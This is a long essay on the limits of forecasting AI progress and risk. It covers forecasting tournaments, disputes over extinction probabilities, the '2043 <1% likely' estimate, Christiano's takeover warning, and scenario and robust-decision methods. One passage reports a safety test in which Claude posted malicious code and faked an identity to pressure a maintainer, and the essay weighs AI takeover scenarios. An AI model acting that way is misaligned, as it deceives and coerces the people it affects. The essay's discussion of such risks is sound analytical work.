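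*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that on Metaculus, a forecasting website, AI systems nearly matched the combined prediction of the site's users but still trailed professional forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says the best people and the best AI systems are too close to separate clearly, though the systems may be slightly ahead in finance. It also quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will never be much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how well anyone can predict them. If they are right, the systems' scores should soon stop rising.

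### Why good short forecasts are not enough

If AI systems do become much better than people at forecasting questions that resolve within a few months, some of that skill would carry over to longer horizons. A system that has read everything relevant will overlook fewer base rates and trends than a tired expert, and such oversights account for many of the wrong forecasts since 2022.

There is much less reason to trust an AI forecaster about 2050 than about the near future. Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, and a system can't learn from its forecasts about 2050 until then. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the early questions had no clear relation to their views on long-term risks, so a good short-range record didn't help to identify whom to believe. Agreement between forecasters is also weak evidence. When Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters whether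 people would catch half as many colds by 2040, one said 7 percent and the other 8.8, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10. All three may have been drawing on the same published opinions.

The systems would also usually lack the help of a market, since few long-range questions have an active one. Without a market price, ForecastBench's basic models did barely better than someone who always says 50 percent, though systems that can search the web and run several models at once should do better. Someone also has to write the questions. A forecaster given a list of possible breakthroughs makes no forecast about one missing from the list, however accurate she is about the others.

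MacIntyre's argument still holds even though a capable enough AI system might think of the missing idea itself. If a model had been able to predict in 2025 how the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, it would have proved it in 2025. Better AI can bring discoveries forward, which may make the years after them harder to foresee because more discoveries will have happened by then.

### Ignorance in principle and ordinary misjudgment

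An error comes from ignorance in principle if nobody could have avoided it with the evidence and concepts of the time. By that standard, most of the wrong forecasts in this record were ordinary misjudgments. In 2022, domain experts had the same evidence about the olympiad as the superforecasters but gave AI almost four times the chance. The 2026 panel could have used the faster trend, which was already public. Cotra made a better forecast in January than in March. People who expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's main problem could have avoided the error by noticing how slowly that figure usually changes.

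Simon and Moravec are harder to classify. Nobody in 1965 or 1988 could have known what methods would make machines good at language, or how long it would take to find them, so neither could have had a good reason for choosing the right date, but both could have given a wider range. Legg knew about as little in 2011, but he expressed that uncertainty as a range of dates, and late 2026 falls well within it.

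Reasoning models were also only partly predictable. A forecaster in 2022 could not have described them in detail or known that progress would speed up in September 2024 rather than slow down. But training methods had changed before, so she had reason to think the rate of progress might change again, in either direction.

The remaining gaps are mostly missing details, such as how a proof would go or which of 4,000 problems a model would solve. Hardly anyone tried to predict these details, so few forecasters got them wrong.

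## What the limits imply for confident claims about AI

In public, people argue less about how a machine will prove a theorem than about whether AI will soon do every job, whether it will ever truly think, and whether it will kill us all. Some are very sure of the answer. The limits on forecasting seem to count against all of them, by reasoning that goes roughly like this:

1. Whether a bold claim about AI's future is true depends partly on discoveries, obstacles and uses that nobody can describe yet.
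2. A forecaster should be confident in such a claim only if she has good evidence that these unknowns will not change the answer.
3. For most bold claims about AI, nobody has such evidence.
4. So nobody should be confident in most bold claims about AI.

"Confident" here means having a credence close to 0 or 1. The first premise applies epistemic incompleteness to AI. The second still allows us to be confident that people will eat bread in 2050, even though we can't foresee every change in farming and diet by then, because thousands of years of bread-eating are good evidence that the unknowns won't matter. A physical law or a wide margin of safety is also good evidence of this. Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which has to be checked separately for each claim.

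### The same test for four claims

"General AI will arrive by 2030" is an existence forecast with a deadline. Trends in test scores support it to some extent, but their pace has changed abruptly, and nobody knows which score would amount to general AI. A credence of 0.95 is therefore hard to justify. Many people who expect general AI soon do not claim to be that sure. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed in June 2026 that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, but a person can expect something with a credence of only 0.6. In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. They are much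 less cautious about what would happen next, writing that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so this claim needs more support than the dates do.

A claim that AI will never do something has to hold for every possible method. A mathematical proof can sometimes establish this, as when Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But people often take such proofs to show more than they do. *Technology Forecasting*, by Gwern Branwen, gives the example of critics who conclude that nobody will solve protein folding well because it belongs to a class of very hard computational problems. The proof concerns the worst cases, but biologists mostly need good answers about proteins that exist.

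"There is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe" leaves both outcomes open, so it is not a confident prediction, but forecasters may still lack grounds for saying 10 percent instead of 1 or 40. "Transformative AI by 2043 is less than 1 percent likely" expresses more than 99 percent confidence that it will not arrive by then, though the claim may sound modest. It therefore needs the same quality of evidence as a claim that transformative AI is 99 percent certain by that date.

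### Why extinction probabilities may be too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that unique events can have probabilities, but they object to governments acting on the numbers people have given for human extinction from AI. They argue that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so someone must be able to justify any number it acts on. They consider three ways to do this.

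A car insurer justifies its estimates by counting accidents among similar drivers. Different definitions of "similar" might change the estimate by 20 percent, which the insurer can tolerate. For extinction from AI, people have proposed reference classes such as extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these indicates how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or to lose control of one.

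Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use theory to model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. This lets them estimate the chance of an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, though they have never seen one. AI forecasters have no comparable theory, because the main unknowns are future technology and how people will govern it.

Forecasters can also rely on judgment. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they gave these probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100:

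| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | near 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' 75th percentile estimate is 48 times their 25th, and at least 100 times the superforecasters' 25th, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Their written reasons were mostly speculation, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity.

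Such wide disagreement shows that many of the estimates are badly wrong, but not whether they are too high or too low. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. In a footnote, they acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave these aside because they think people who want restrictive policies have to justify their estimates. That may be a fair rule for politics, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

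### Errors that a track record may hide

If nobody can justify a probability directly, a forecaster's track record may not justify it either. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does too, except that G never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. They answer different questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F's record may not look better than G's, even though F is clearly the better forecaster.

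Let ε be G's minimum, 0.01. When the true probability p is below ε, G's error adds (ε − p)² to the expected Brier score. Averaged over all questions, this comes to

∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3 ≈ 0.0000003

Chance makes the score on a single question vary by about 0.3, roughly a million times F's expected advantage. For F to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better, each forecaster would have to make on the order of 1/ε⁶ forecasts, or a trillion. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes very low probabilities for events that happen more heavily, the number is around a hundred million.

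Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they conclude that a forecaster's tendency to overestimate rare events is "empirically undetectable". If F and G answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out when we compared them, and about 80,000 questions would be enough to detect the tendency. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1 percent, about 800 would be enough. G's forecasts would imply that eight of these events would happen, but only about four would.

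Their conclusion is still right about extinction, but for a simpler reason. Nobody has made hundreds of forecasts about disasters similar to an AI takeover and checked them against what happened. Distinguishing a risk of one in 10,000 from one in a million would take tens of thousands of such forecasts.

They also suggest that scoring rules may push estimates upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of 0 to an event that then happens, so someone unsure of the risk may prefer the top of her range. But as they note elsewhere in the essay, her best report is the average. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 2 percent, she should say about 1 percent. This is a hundred times the lower figure, but it isn't inflated, because it is her credence.

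### Whether one can avoid giving a number

Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that everyone makes forecasts, whether or not they use numbers. Hickman points out that Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that readers could interpret in very different ways.

She also argues that numbers help people without a clear reference class to reason about what would change their minds. She imagines a person who puts extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1 percent chance. In fact these numbers contradict one another, because the possibility of an attack alone contributes

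0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

That is one in 100,000, ten times the person's initial credence. The mistake in the example supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had said only "almost impossible", "worrying" and "unlikely".

Hickman's example of successful forecasting is less relevant. In December 2021 Metaculus users gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They had raised it to 70 percent by 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine", and the invasion began on 24 February. But countries have often invaded their neighbours, and this question had an answer within weeks. Hickman also hopes that short-range forecasts about AI will show whose models of the future to trust, but the early results of the 2022 tournament give this little support.

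Bayesians, who think rational uncertainty always takes the form of credences, go further and argue that people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. A government that declines to spend $50 million to prevent a $1 billion accident is acting as if the probability of the accident is below 5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development and say the restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. Hickman asks, "by how much?" Narayanan and Kapoor also describe the 15 percent given by Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, as about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic. That implies a threshold of about 0.015 percent, so they seem to have at least a rough scale in mind.

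The Bayesian reply is right that doing nothing is also a choice, but the government's refusal shows at most whether its credence is above or below 5 percent. It doesn't show even that if the government follows a rule other than minimising expected loss. The government may also think that the precaution wouldn't work. Policy should be based on how much a measure would reduce the risk. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes this point with asteroids. If we were certain to deflect any that threatened us, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but we would still have to build the equipment.

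Even a small reduction in a large risk can justify substantial measures. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers notes that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because, when the stakes are this high, even a tiny invented probability can justify drastic measures. This is a good reason to ask how a probability was estimated, but assuming without evidence that the probability is zero would be no better.

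### The dispute in 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within a decade. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that people outside the field would take this for an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction from AI. Tim Harford makes a similar complaint in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as giving 10 percent over 20 years once and more than 50 percent another time. Hinton may have been answering slightly different questions, but a reader who saw only one figure could easily mistake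 it for a settled view.

Harford also describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock that tries to give such estimates a better basis. It has AI systems forecast losses of various sizes, from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population, and people will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses. The systems put the chance of AI causing a loss of the largest size at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. The approach resembles the astronomers' method, but physics connects small asteroids with large ones, while nobody knows whether accidents that kill a thousand people are a guide to how likely AI is to kill a billion. The method would miss a takeover that came without smaller disasters first.

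Even a correct numerical forecast may be of little use. Harford gives an example from the planner Kees van der Heijden, in which a mainframe manufacturer carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't ask what kind of machine would supply it. The forecast could have been perfect and still left the company unprepared for laptops.

Gowers, unlike both sides, joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he should be. He says he is "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position. His choice makes sense if the stakes are high and more thought might reduce the uncertainty, and it doesn't require him to choose between estimates of 1 and 10 percent.

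### Who has to prove what

Many disagreements about AI's future have little to do with technical facts, according to Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*. They set aside whether AI's effects will be good or bad, and divide people by whether they think it will transform society at all:

| | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | Transformation is likely, provided that current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible (Nick Bostrom) | Transformation is inevitable (Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil, Mustafa Suleyman) |
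| Sceptics | Long-range prediction is worthwhile, but transformationalists use the wrong models (Theodore Modis) | Long-range prediction is meaningless or should not be a priority (Margaret Boden, Daron Acemoglu) |

Anyone who takes a position has to answer three questions, at least implicitly:

- Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise it?
- Over what periods can people sensibly predict technology?
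- Will technological progress speed up, stay steady or stagnate?

Fisher and Severini argue that science can't prove any of the answers about AGI's future, and that transformationalists, who believe AGI is on the horizon, have an especially heavy burden of argument. Transformationalists must show that non-biological intelligence is possible and identifiable, that history follows much the same pattern over the long term, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Strong transformationalists must also be certain of all this. Fisher and Severini think the burden matters because people who believe AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, which makes AGI more likely.

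They are right about the strong form of the claim, but they demand too much support for the weak form. A machine does not have to be intelligent in any philosophical sense to take over an accountant's work. Nor does progress have to be exponential, since steady progress would also reach human level eventually unless something stopped it. More importantly, the burden of proof depends on how confident a person is, not on which outcome she expects. A sceptic who is 99 percent sure that AGI will not arrive by 2050 has to justify much more than someone who gives it a 40 percent chance.

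### The record on both sides

Confident sceptics have made serious mistakes, so their record is not a reason to put the burden of proof on their opponents. Modis is known for fitting S-shaped curves, which rise quickly and then level off, to many kinds of growth. In 2005 he fitted one to the spread of the internet and predicted that use would settle at around 72 percent. Fisher and Severini report that about 92 percent of Americans now use it. Modis had called the forecast notional, and he was right that growth would slow, but he could not tell from the curve where it would stop.

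The psychologist Steven Pinker has repeatedly doubted that AI would improve much further. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) recalls a 2022 argument about language models that could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to manage it and Pinker guessed that they would not, but the next generation could. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says there is no compelling argument that it will do so at any particular point. He chose his examples to win a dispute, so they don't show how often sceptics are wrong. Pinker has since replied in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

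The economist Acemoglu was more careful, limiting his estimates of AI's economic effects to ten years. It is too early to judge them. He also argued that models trained on human behaviour will not outperform people without good information about the right outcome. The recent proofs do not refute this argument, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct.

Transformationalists have a poor record too. In the early twentieth century the historian Henry Adams extended the growth in coal production into a general law of progress. He predicted that technological change would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that machines would do better within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* notes a worldwide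 shortage of radiologists in 2022. It also lists 31 dated predictions of self-driving cars, of which 27 had failed by 2023 and the other four had not come due. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so most of these forecasters were wrong about the date but right that the technology would exist.

### Ten steps to 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for a contest whose judges gave the event a probability of about 10 to 45 percent. They use a demanding definition, under which AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than $25 an hour. They multiply ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps:

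| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn jobs faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not delay it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not delay it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not delay it | 90% |
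| Depressions do not delay it | 95% |

The product is 0.4 percent. The five technical steps alone give about 1.1 percent, so the figure would not be much higher even without wars or regulation.

Gwern explains how such a calculation can go wrong. A forecaster should ask whether any design might work, rather than whether a particular design might fail, as a critic does. Someone who told the Wright brothers that they would never fly like a bird would have been right, but people now fly in balloons, helicopters and jets. Gwern accepts such criticism when a physical law rules out every route, or when every route has to pass through the same difficult step.

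Gwern's essay is about technology in general, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite it and try to answer its objection before anyone applies it to their forecast. They concede that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated" to give a low result. But they say their steps are general enough to cover many routes, since any AI that does most of the world's work must be affordable and will need a great many chips. This is a good but partial answer. If every design needs a supply of chips that has a 46 percent chance of existing, the chance that any design succeeds is at most 46 percent, however many designs there are.

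The answer is weaker for the cost step, which lowers the total most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, and calculate that a program needing that much would cost about $1 million an hour at 2023 prices. They allow for error by giving an 80 percent chance that AI will need between one ten-thousandth and ten thousand times the brain's computing. But an algorithm that nobody has thought of could do the same work much more cheaply, as an aeroplane flies without flapping. The probability of the cost step is a single estimate about something unknown, and raising it from 16 percent to 80 percent would make the total five times as high, though still only 2 percent.

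The probability of each step also has to be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each a 50 percent chance, and arrived at about 2 percent. He had not raised the later probabilities to account for success in the earlier stages, and Trump won the nomination. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this mistake by assuming, for example, that companies would build chip factories much faster in a world close to AGI, though whether they adjusted enough is a matter of judgment.

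Recent AI successes in mathematics do not refute the forecast in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely". The paper says that an AI as intelligent as a person could write well-cited scientific papers by 2043 and still be too expensive to count. The definition may therefore explain much of the gap between the paper's 0.4 percent estimate and other forecasters' higher figures. But a cost above $25 an hour would reassure few of the people who worry about powerful AI.

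### Christiano's "high risk"

In November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He called the warning his most important sentence.

The deadline, November 2029, is exact. Christiano narrowed "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and that even a president who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person facing the US military. The term still has borderline cases, such as one in which AI ran most companies and ministries and people could switch it off but never did. The prediction is also general. It does not say how a takeover would happen, so it is less likely to be wrong than any particular story of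 one.

"High" is the vaguest word in the sentence. Christiano said it was hard to give a figure, but that if development continues as fast as possible, the risk is "something like a coin flip". He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would be exceptionally high even then. A week later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if there was no slowdown.

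These figures are consistent. A 50 percent chance over three years is about 21 percent a year if the annual risk is constant, which fits "significantly more than 10 percent". If a takeover requires superintelligence, the figures also imply that a superintelligence built at full speed would have well over a 30 percent chance of taking over within the year. Christiano did not say how likely a slowdown is, so nobody can work out his overall probability for the three years.

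Christiano had become more definite over the autumn. In September he had warned only of "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Reporters went further than he did. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) turned his "more like 10 than 1" into "about 10", although 6 percent would also fit. In Wells's subtitle, AI will "probably" kill most of us. Christiano had said that AI was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below one half.

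His evidence supports some parts of the claim better than others. Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month, which is good evidence of rapidly growing ability. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that, as evidence of the danger, he described a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code and then created a false identity to pressure the person maintaining the software. This shows that a model can deceive people to complete a task, but not how likely such behaviour is to end in a takeover. Nobody has a record of past takeovers or a theory from which to estimate that likelihood.

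Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore applies to Christiano's numbers, and we should not treat his 50 percent estimate as a measurement. But it applies equally to anyone who calls the risk negligible, because they would have to be nearly certain either that no such AI will exist by 2029 or that people will be able to control it. If governments respond to the warning by slowing development and no takeover follows, that won't test Christiano's estimate, which assumes no slowdown. Even without a slowdown, a single outcome can't show that 50 percent was wrong.

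### Less confidence in both directions

A forecaster who accepts that unknowns could undermine her reasoning should move towards what she would believe without it. Suppose she agrees with the 0.4 percent for 2043, but thinks there is one chance in ten that the framework is flawed. If it is, she would say 20 percent, which is within the contest judges' range:

(0.9 × 0.4%) + (0.1 × 20%) ≈ 2.4%

Her credence becomes six times as high. Now suppose someone else is 95 percent sure that general AI will arrive by 2030, sees one chance in five that her reasoning is flawed, and would otherwise say 30 percent:

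(0.8 × 95%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 82%

The same kind of doubt raises a very low probability and lowers a very high one. Each forecaster falls back on whatever broader evidence she has, so doubt does not turn every probability into 50 percent.

Ignorance alone can't justify a confident claim about AI. In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 20 ways the world could fail to have transformative AGI by 2043 and two ways it could succeed. Treating all 22 as equally likely gives a starting estimate of 9 percent. As they admit, someone who listed two failures and 20 successes could have started from 91 percent by the same method.

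Even if nobody can foresee the future of AI, it therefore does not follow that the future will be much like the present. "AI will change little this century" is itself a confident forecast, since it rules out every route to large change, including those nobody has thought of. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not make that forecast, and estimate a 41 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2100. To adapt their earlier calculation to that date, they drop the step about fast learning, because there would be time to train AI at human speed, and raise the probability of low enough costs from 16 to 75 percent.

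## Preparing for futures that cannot be predicted in detail

A student who starts medical school in Britain in 2027 will become a consultant radiologist in about 2039. The health service has to decide now how many radiologists to train, even though nobody can say how well machines will read scans by then.

Anticipation means preparing for possible futures, whether or not anyone has predicted them. It requires less from forecasters than a plan built around one expected outcome. But every method of anticipation relies on some claims about the future, and none can describe a possibility that nobody has thought of.

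### Building scenarios

A scenario is a description of one way the future might go, including how it would come about. The oil company Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s, when Pierre Wack's planning team asked managers to think through a sharp rise in the price of oil shortly before one happened. Recipes vary, but a typical one is:

1. Choose the decision that the scenarios should inform, and a date.
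2. List what could affect it, and separate what seems settled from what is uncertain.
3. Pick the two uncertain factors that matter most.
4. Combine them to get four outlines, and write a story of how each could come about.
5. Check how each available plan would work in each story.
6. Note early signs that would show which story is coming true.

For the health service, the two factors might be whether machines will read scans without a doctor checking the results, and whether the number of scans will double. In one of the four stories, regulators approve unsupervised machines in 2034, scans become cheap, and family doctors order one for every patient with back pain.

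Scenarios can get people to take seriously an outcome they would otherwise dismiss, and they can be useful even if none of them comes true. Virmajoki similarly advises describing contexts instead of predicting events. But scenarios include only what the team thought to ask about. Naval planners in 1937 could have written careful scenarios about better batteries and longer wars, but none would have included a nuclear reactor.

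### Plausible instead of probable

Scenario builders usually say that a scenario must be plausible but need not be probable. Plausibility is especially important in research on responsible innovation, which studies how society can influence a technology during its development. Urueña (2022) argues in *Responsibility through Anticipation* that people with different knowledge and interests should examine together whether an imagined future is plausible and whether they would want it. A panel on the radiology scenarios might include a radiologist, a software engineer, a patient and a lawyer. For each step in a story, they could ask what would have to happen first, who would have to agree, and whether anything similar has happened before. They would then revise or drop any story with a step that nobody could defend.

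Plausibility works best as a minimum standard for scenarios. People who rank scenarios by plausibility are likely to repeat the mistake of the analysts Tversky and Kahneman studied, because details that make a story more convincing also make it less likely to come true.

People also judge plausibility by what they already know. A 1930 panel that included Robert Millikan would probably have rejected a story about atomic bombs. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann describes a further difficulty he calls "plausibility squared", which arises when people judge what could happen inside a future world that is itself only more or less plausible. For example, it may be plausible that machines will do most paid work by 2060, but it is much harder to judge whether voters in that world would want a universal income, because they would have grown up with such machines and we have not.

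### Policies that do acceptably in many futures

Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, starts from the available policies. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, 2003) proposes that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. The method is for cases of "deep uncertainty", which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) describes as cases where the people involved do not know or cannot agree how actions, consequences and probabilities are related.

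Analysts first agree with the people affected on the goals, the possible policies and the uncertain quantities. They then use a computer model to test each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, look for what the failures have in common, and change the policy to deal with those failures. A policy is robust if it does acceptably across most of the futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

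The four radiology scenarios are enough to show the idea. Suppose the health service can halve the number of radiologists it trains, keep the number as it is, or keep the number but also teach all of them to perform operations guided by scans. The table gives invented net benefits in millions of pounds:

| Policy | Machines work alone, scans steady | Machines work alone, scans double | Doctors must check, scans steady | Doctors must check, scans double | Expected value | Largest regret |
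|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve training | 220 | 200 | 40 | −150 | 104 | 280 |
| Keep training | −50 | −40 | 90 | 130 | 17 | 270 |
| Broaden training | 90 | 100 | 60 | 70 | 83 | 130 |

The expected values assume that machines have a 60 percent chance of working alone and that, whether or not they do, scans are as likely to double as not. The four futures then have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Regret is the difference between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future. For example, if scans double and doctors still have to check them, halving training loses 150 when keeping it would have gained 130, so the regret is 280.

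Halving training has the highest expected value. Broadening it is never the best policy in any of the four futures, but it gains at least £60 million in all of them, and its largest regret is less than half that of the others. Choosing it costs £21 million in expected value, which is roughly the price of insurance against being badly wrong about the machines. (This differs from the worst-case rule for ranges of probabilities, because regret counts missed gains as well as losses.)

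The table also shows how much the health service needs to know. Let p be the probability that machines will work alone. If scans are still equally likely to double or not, the expected values are:

Halve: 210p − 55(1 − p)

Keep: −45p + 110(1 − p)

Broaden: 95p + 65(1 − p)

Broadening has the highest expected value if p is between about 24 and 51 percent. An official who puts p at 30 percent and another who puts it at 50 can therefore agree on the policy without settling their disagreement about machines. They need a better forecast only if one of their estimates falls outside that range.

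Lempert (2025) warns in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the search for predictions can be counterproductive and even dangerous. This is true when forecasters hide their uncertainty, but a good forecast still has value here. If better evidence raised p to 95 percent, the health service could halve training and expect to gain about £100 million more than by broadening it.

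### How the choice of futures brings probabilities back

Critics can object that choosing which futures to consider still involves implicit judgments about probability. Suppose a minister is sure that machines will always need a doctor and deletes the first two columns. Keeping training as it is then has zero regret, because it has the best result in both remaining futures. Deleting a future has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, but the minister never has to state or defend that number.

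Adding futures to the table can also change the answer. If machines learned to perform the operations too, broadening training might lose £40 million, and no policy would be safe in every future. Whether that future belongs in the table depends on how likely it seems. An asteroid destroying every hospital in Britain, for example, is too unlikely to include.

If analysts count the futures in which each option succeeds, the result also depends on how they divide the futures. Suppose an option succeeds if it gains at least £50 million. Halving training and keeping it then each succeed in two futures out of four. If an analyst splits each future with independent machines into one with a British supplier and one with a foreign supplier, halving training succeeds in four futures out of six and keeping it in only two. Counting gives every future the same weight, which amounts to judging them equally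 likely, even if the analyst didn't intend to.

The objection seems right, but the method is still useful. Deciding that a future is likely enough to consider takes much less evidence than deciding whether its probability is 30 or 50 percent. Analysts can also wait until the end to consider probabilities, as in the radiology case, and ask only whether the true value is likely to be above or below a threshold.

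A more serious problem is that the model may leave out possibilities, and running more futures doesn't add them. A model with ten uncertain quantities can produce a million futures, but they all vary the same ten quantities. Unless a policy works for a general reason, its success in those futures isn't evidence that it would cope with something the model left out. Doctors with several skills would probably help in many situations that nobody has modelled, whereas a policy tuned to the million modelled futures might not.

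### Whether governance needs the future at all

Nordmann has a more basic objection. Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, argues that governing new technology well does not require knowledge of the future, even tentative knowledge. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A radically new technology would help to create a different world, whose people would have different experiences and values.
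2. To judge the technology's effects, we would have to know about breakthroughs and people that do not exist yet.
3. We cannot know about these, so trying to anticipate the effects is an incoherent task.
4. We can still prepare for surprises in the world we know, judge today's plans by whether we want what they promise, and watch the consequences as they appear.
5. Responsible governance needs only what the fourth step provides.

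Firefighters train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power station, and learner drivers expect a child to run after a ball. Nordmann says they are preparing for kinds of accidents that have happened before, not for a new world. Trying too hard to imagine the future can distract people from the present. Nordmann's example is fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers because they expected the latest science to determine where energy would come from. Calling a scenario a "possible future" also privileges it, because people start to expect it or brace for it. Nordmann would rather treat a scenario as a proposal for another way of living, which people can accept or reject.

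People who build scenarios reply that this misdescribes their work. Urueña separates four approaches to the future, roughly predicting it, planning for it strategically, exploring alternatives, and critically examining the visions people already hold. Nordmann's criticisms apply mainly to anticipation that claims knowledge of what is coming. Nordmann recommends thought experiments and the assessment of visions, which Urueña also counts as anticipation. Urueña also reports replies from Simone van der Burg, who says that anticipation keeps people from making decisions blindly, and Marianne Boenink, who says that carefully made scenarios emphasise how easily things could turn out differently.

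This dispute is partly about the word "anticipation" and partly about timing. David Collingridge described the timing problem in 1980. People can still change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. Nordmann's advice to watch consequences as they appear is therefore weakest where the consequences are hard to reverse.

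The fifth step is also too strong. Nordmann accepts that rising sea levels call for action because the rise is already part of the present world. But a government that builds a sea wall to last until 2080 relies on a forecast of how fast the sea will rise. Nordmann's argument is better read as an objection to forecasting how people will live with inventions that need several breakthroughs.

Thinking ahead can be useful even when nobody can predict a technology's effects in detail. Nordmann used mind-reading machines as an example of a technology whose effects on privacy nobody could sensibly anticipate. In 2023 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used brain scans to work out the gist of stories that people were listening to. Each person had to spend about 16 hours in the scanner first, and could defeat the program by thinking about something else. The next year Colorado extended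 its privacy law to brain data, which legislators could do without knowing what life with mind-reading machines would be like.

### When forecasting applies

The recent comparison by van Veen and Ortt helps show when each approach is suitable. It draws on four case studies, covering quantum technologies in healthcare, fusion energy, defence technologies and the emergence of technology clusters. The methods were scenario planning, Delphi surveys, horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change) and software that looks for faint signals in large amounts of data.

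Van Veen and Ortt consider forecasting suitable when further inquiry could supply most of the missing knowledge. By that standard, it might suit a price in thirty years but not a new use next year. They conclude that the time horizon matters only under certain kinds of uncertainty. Each method has built-in weaknesses, so they recommend combining methods when uncertainty is high.

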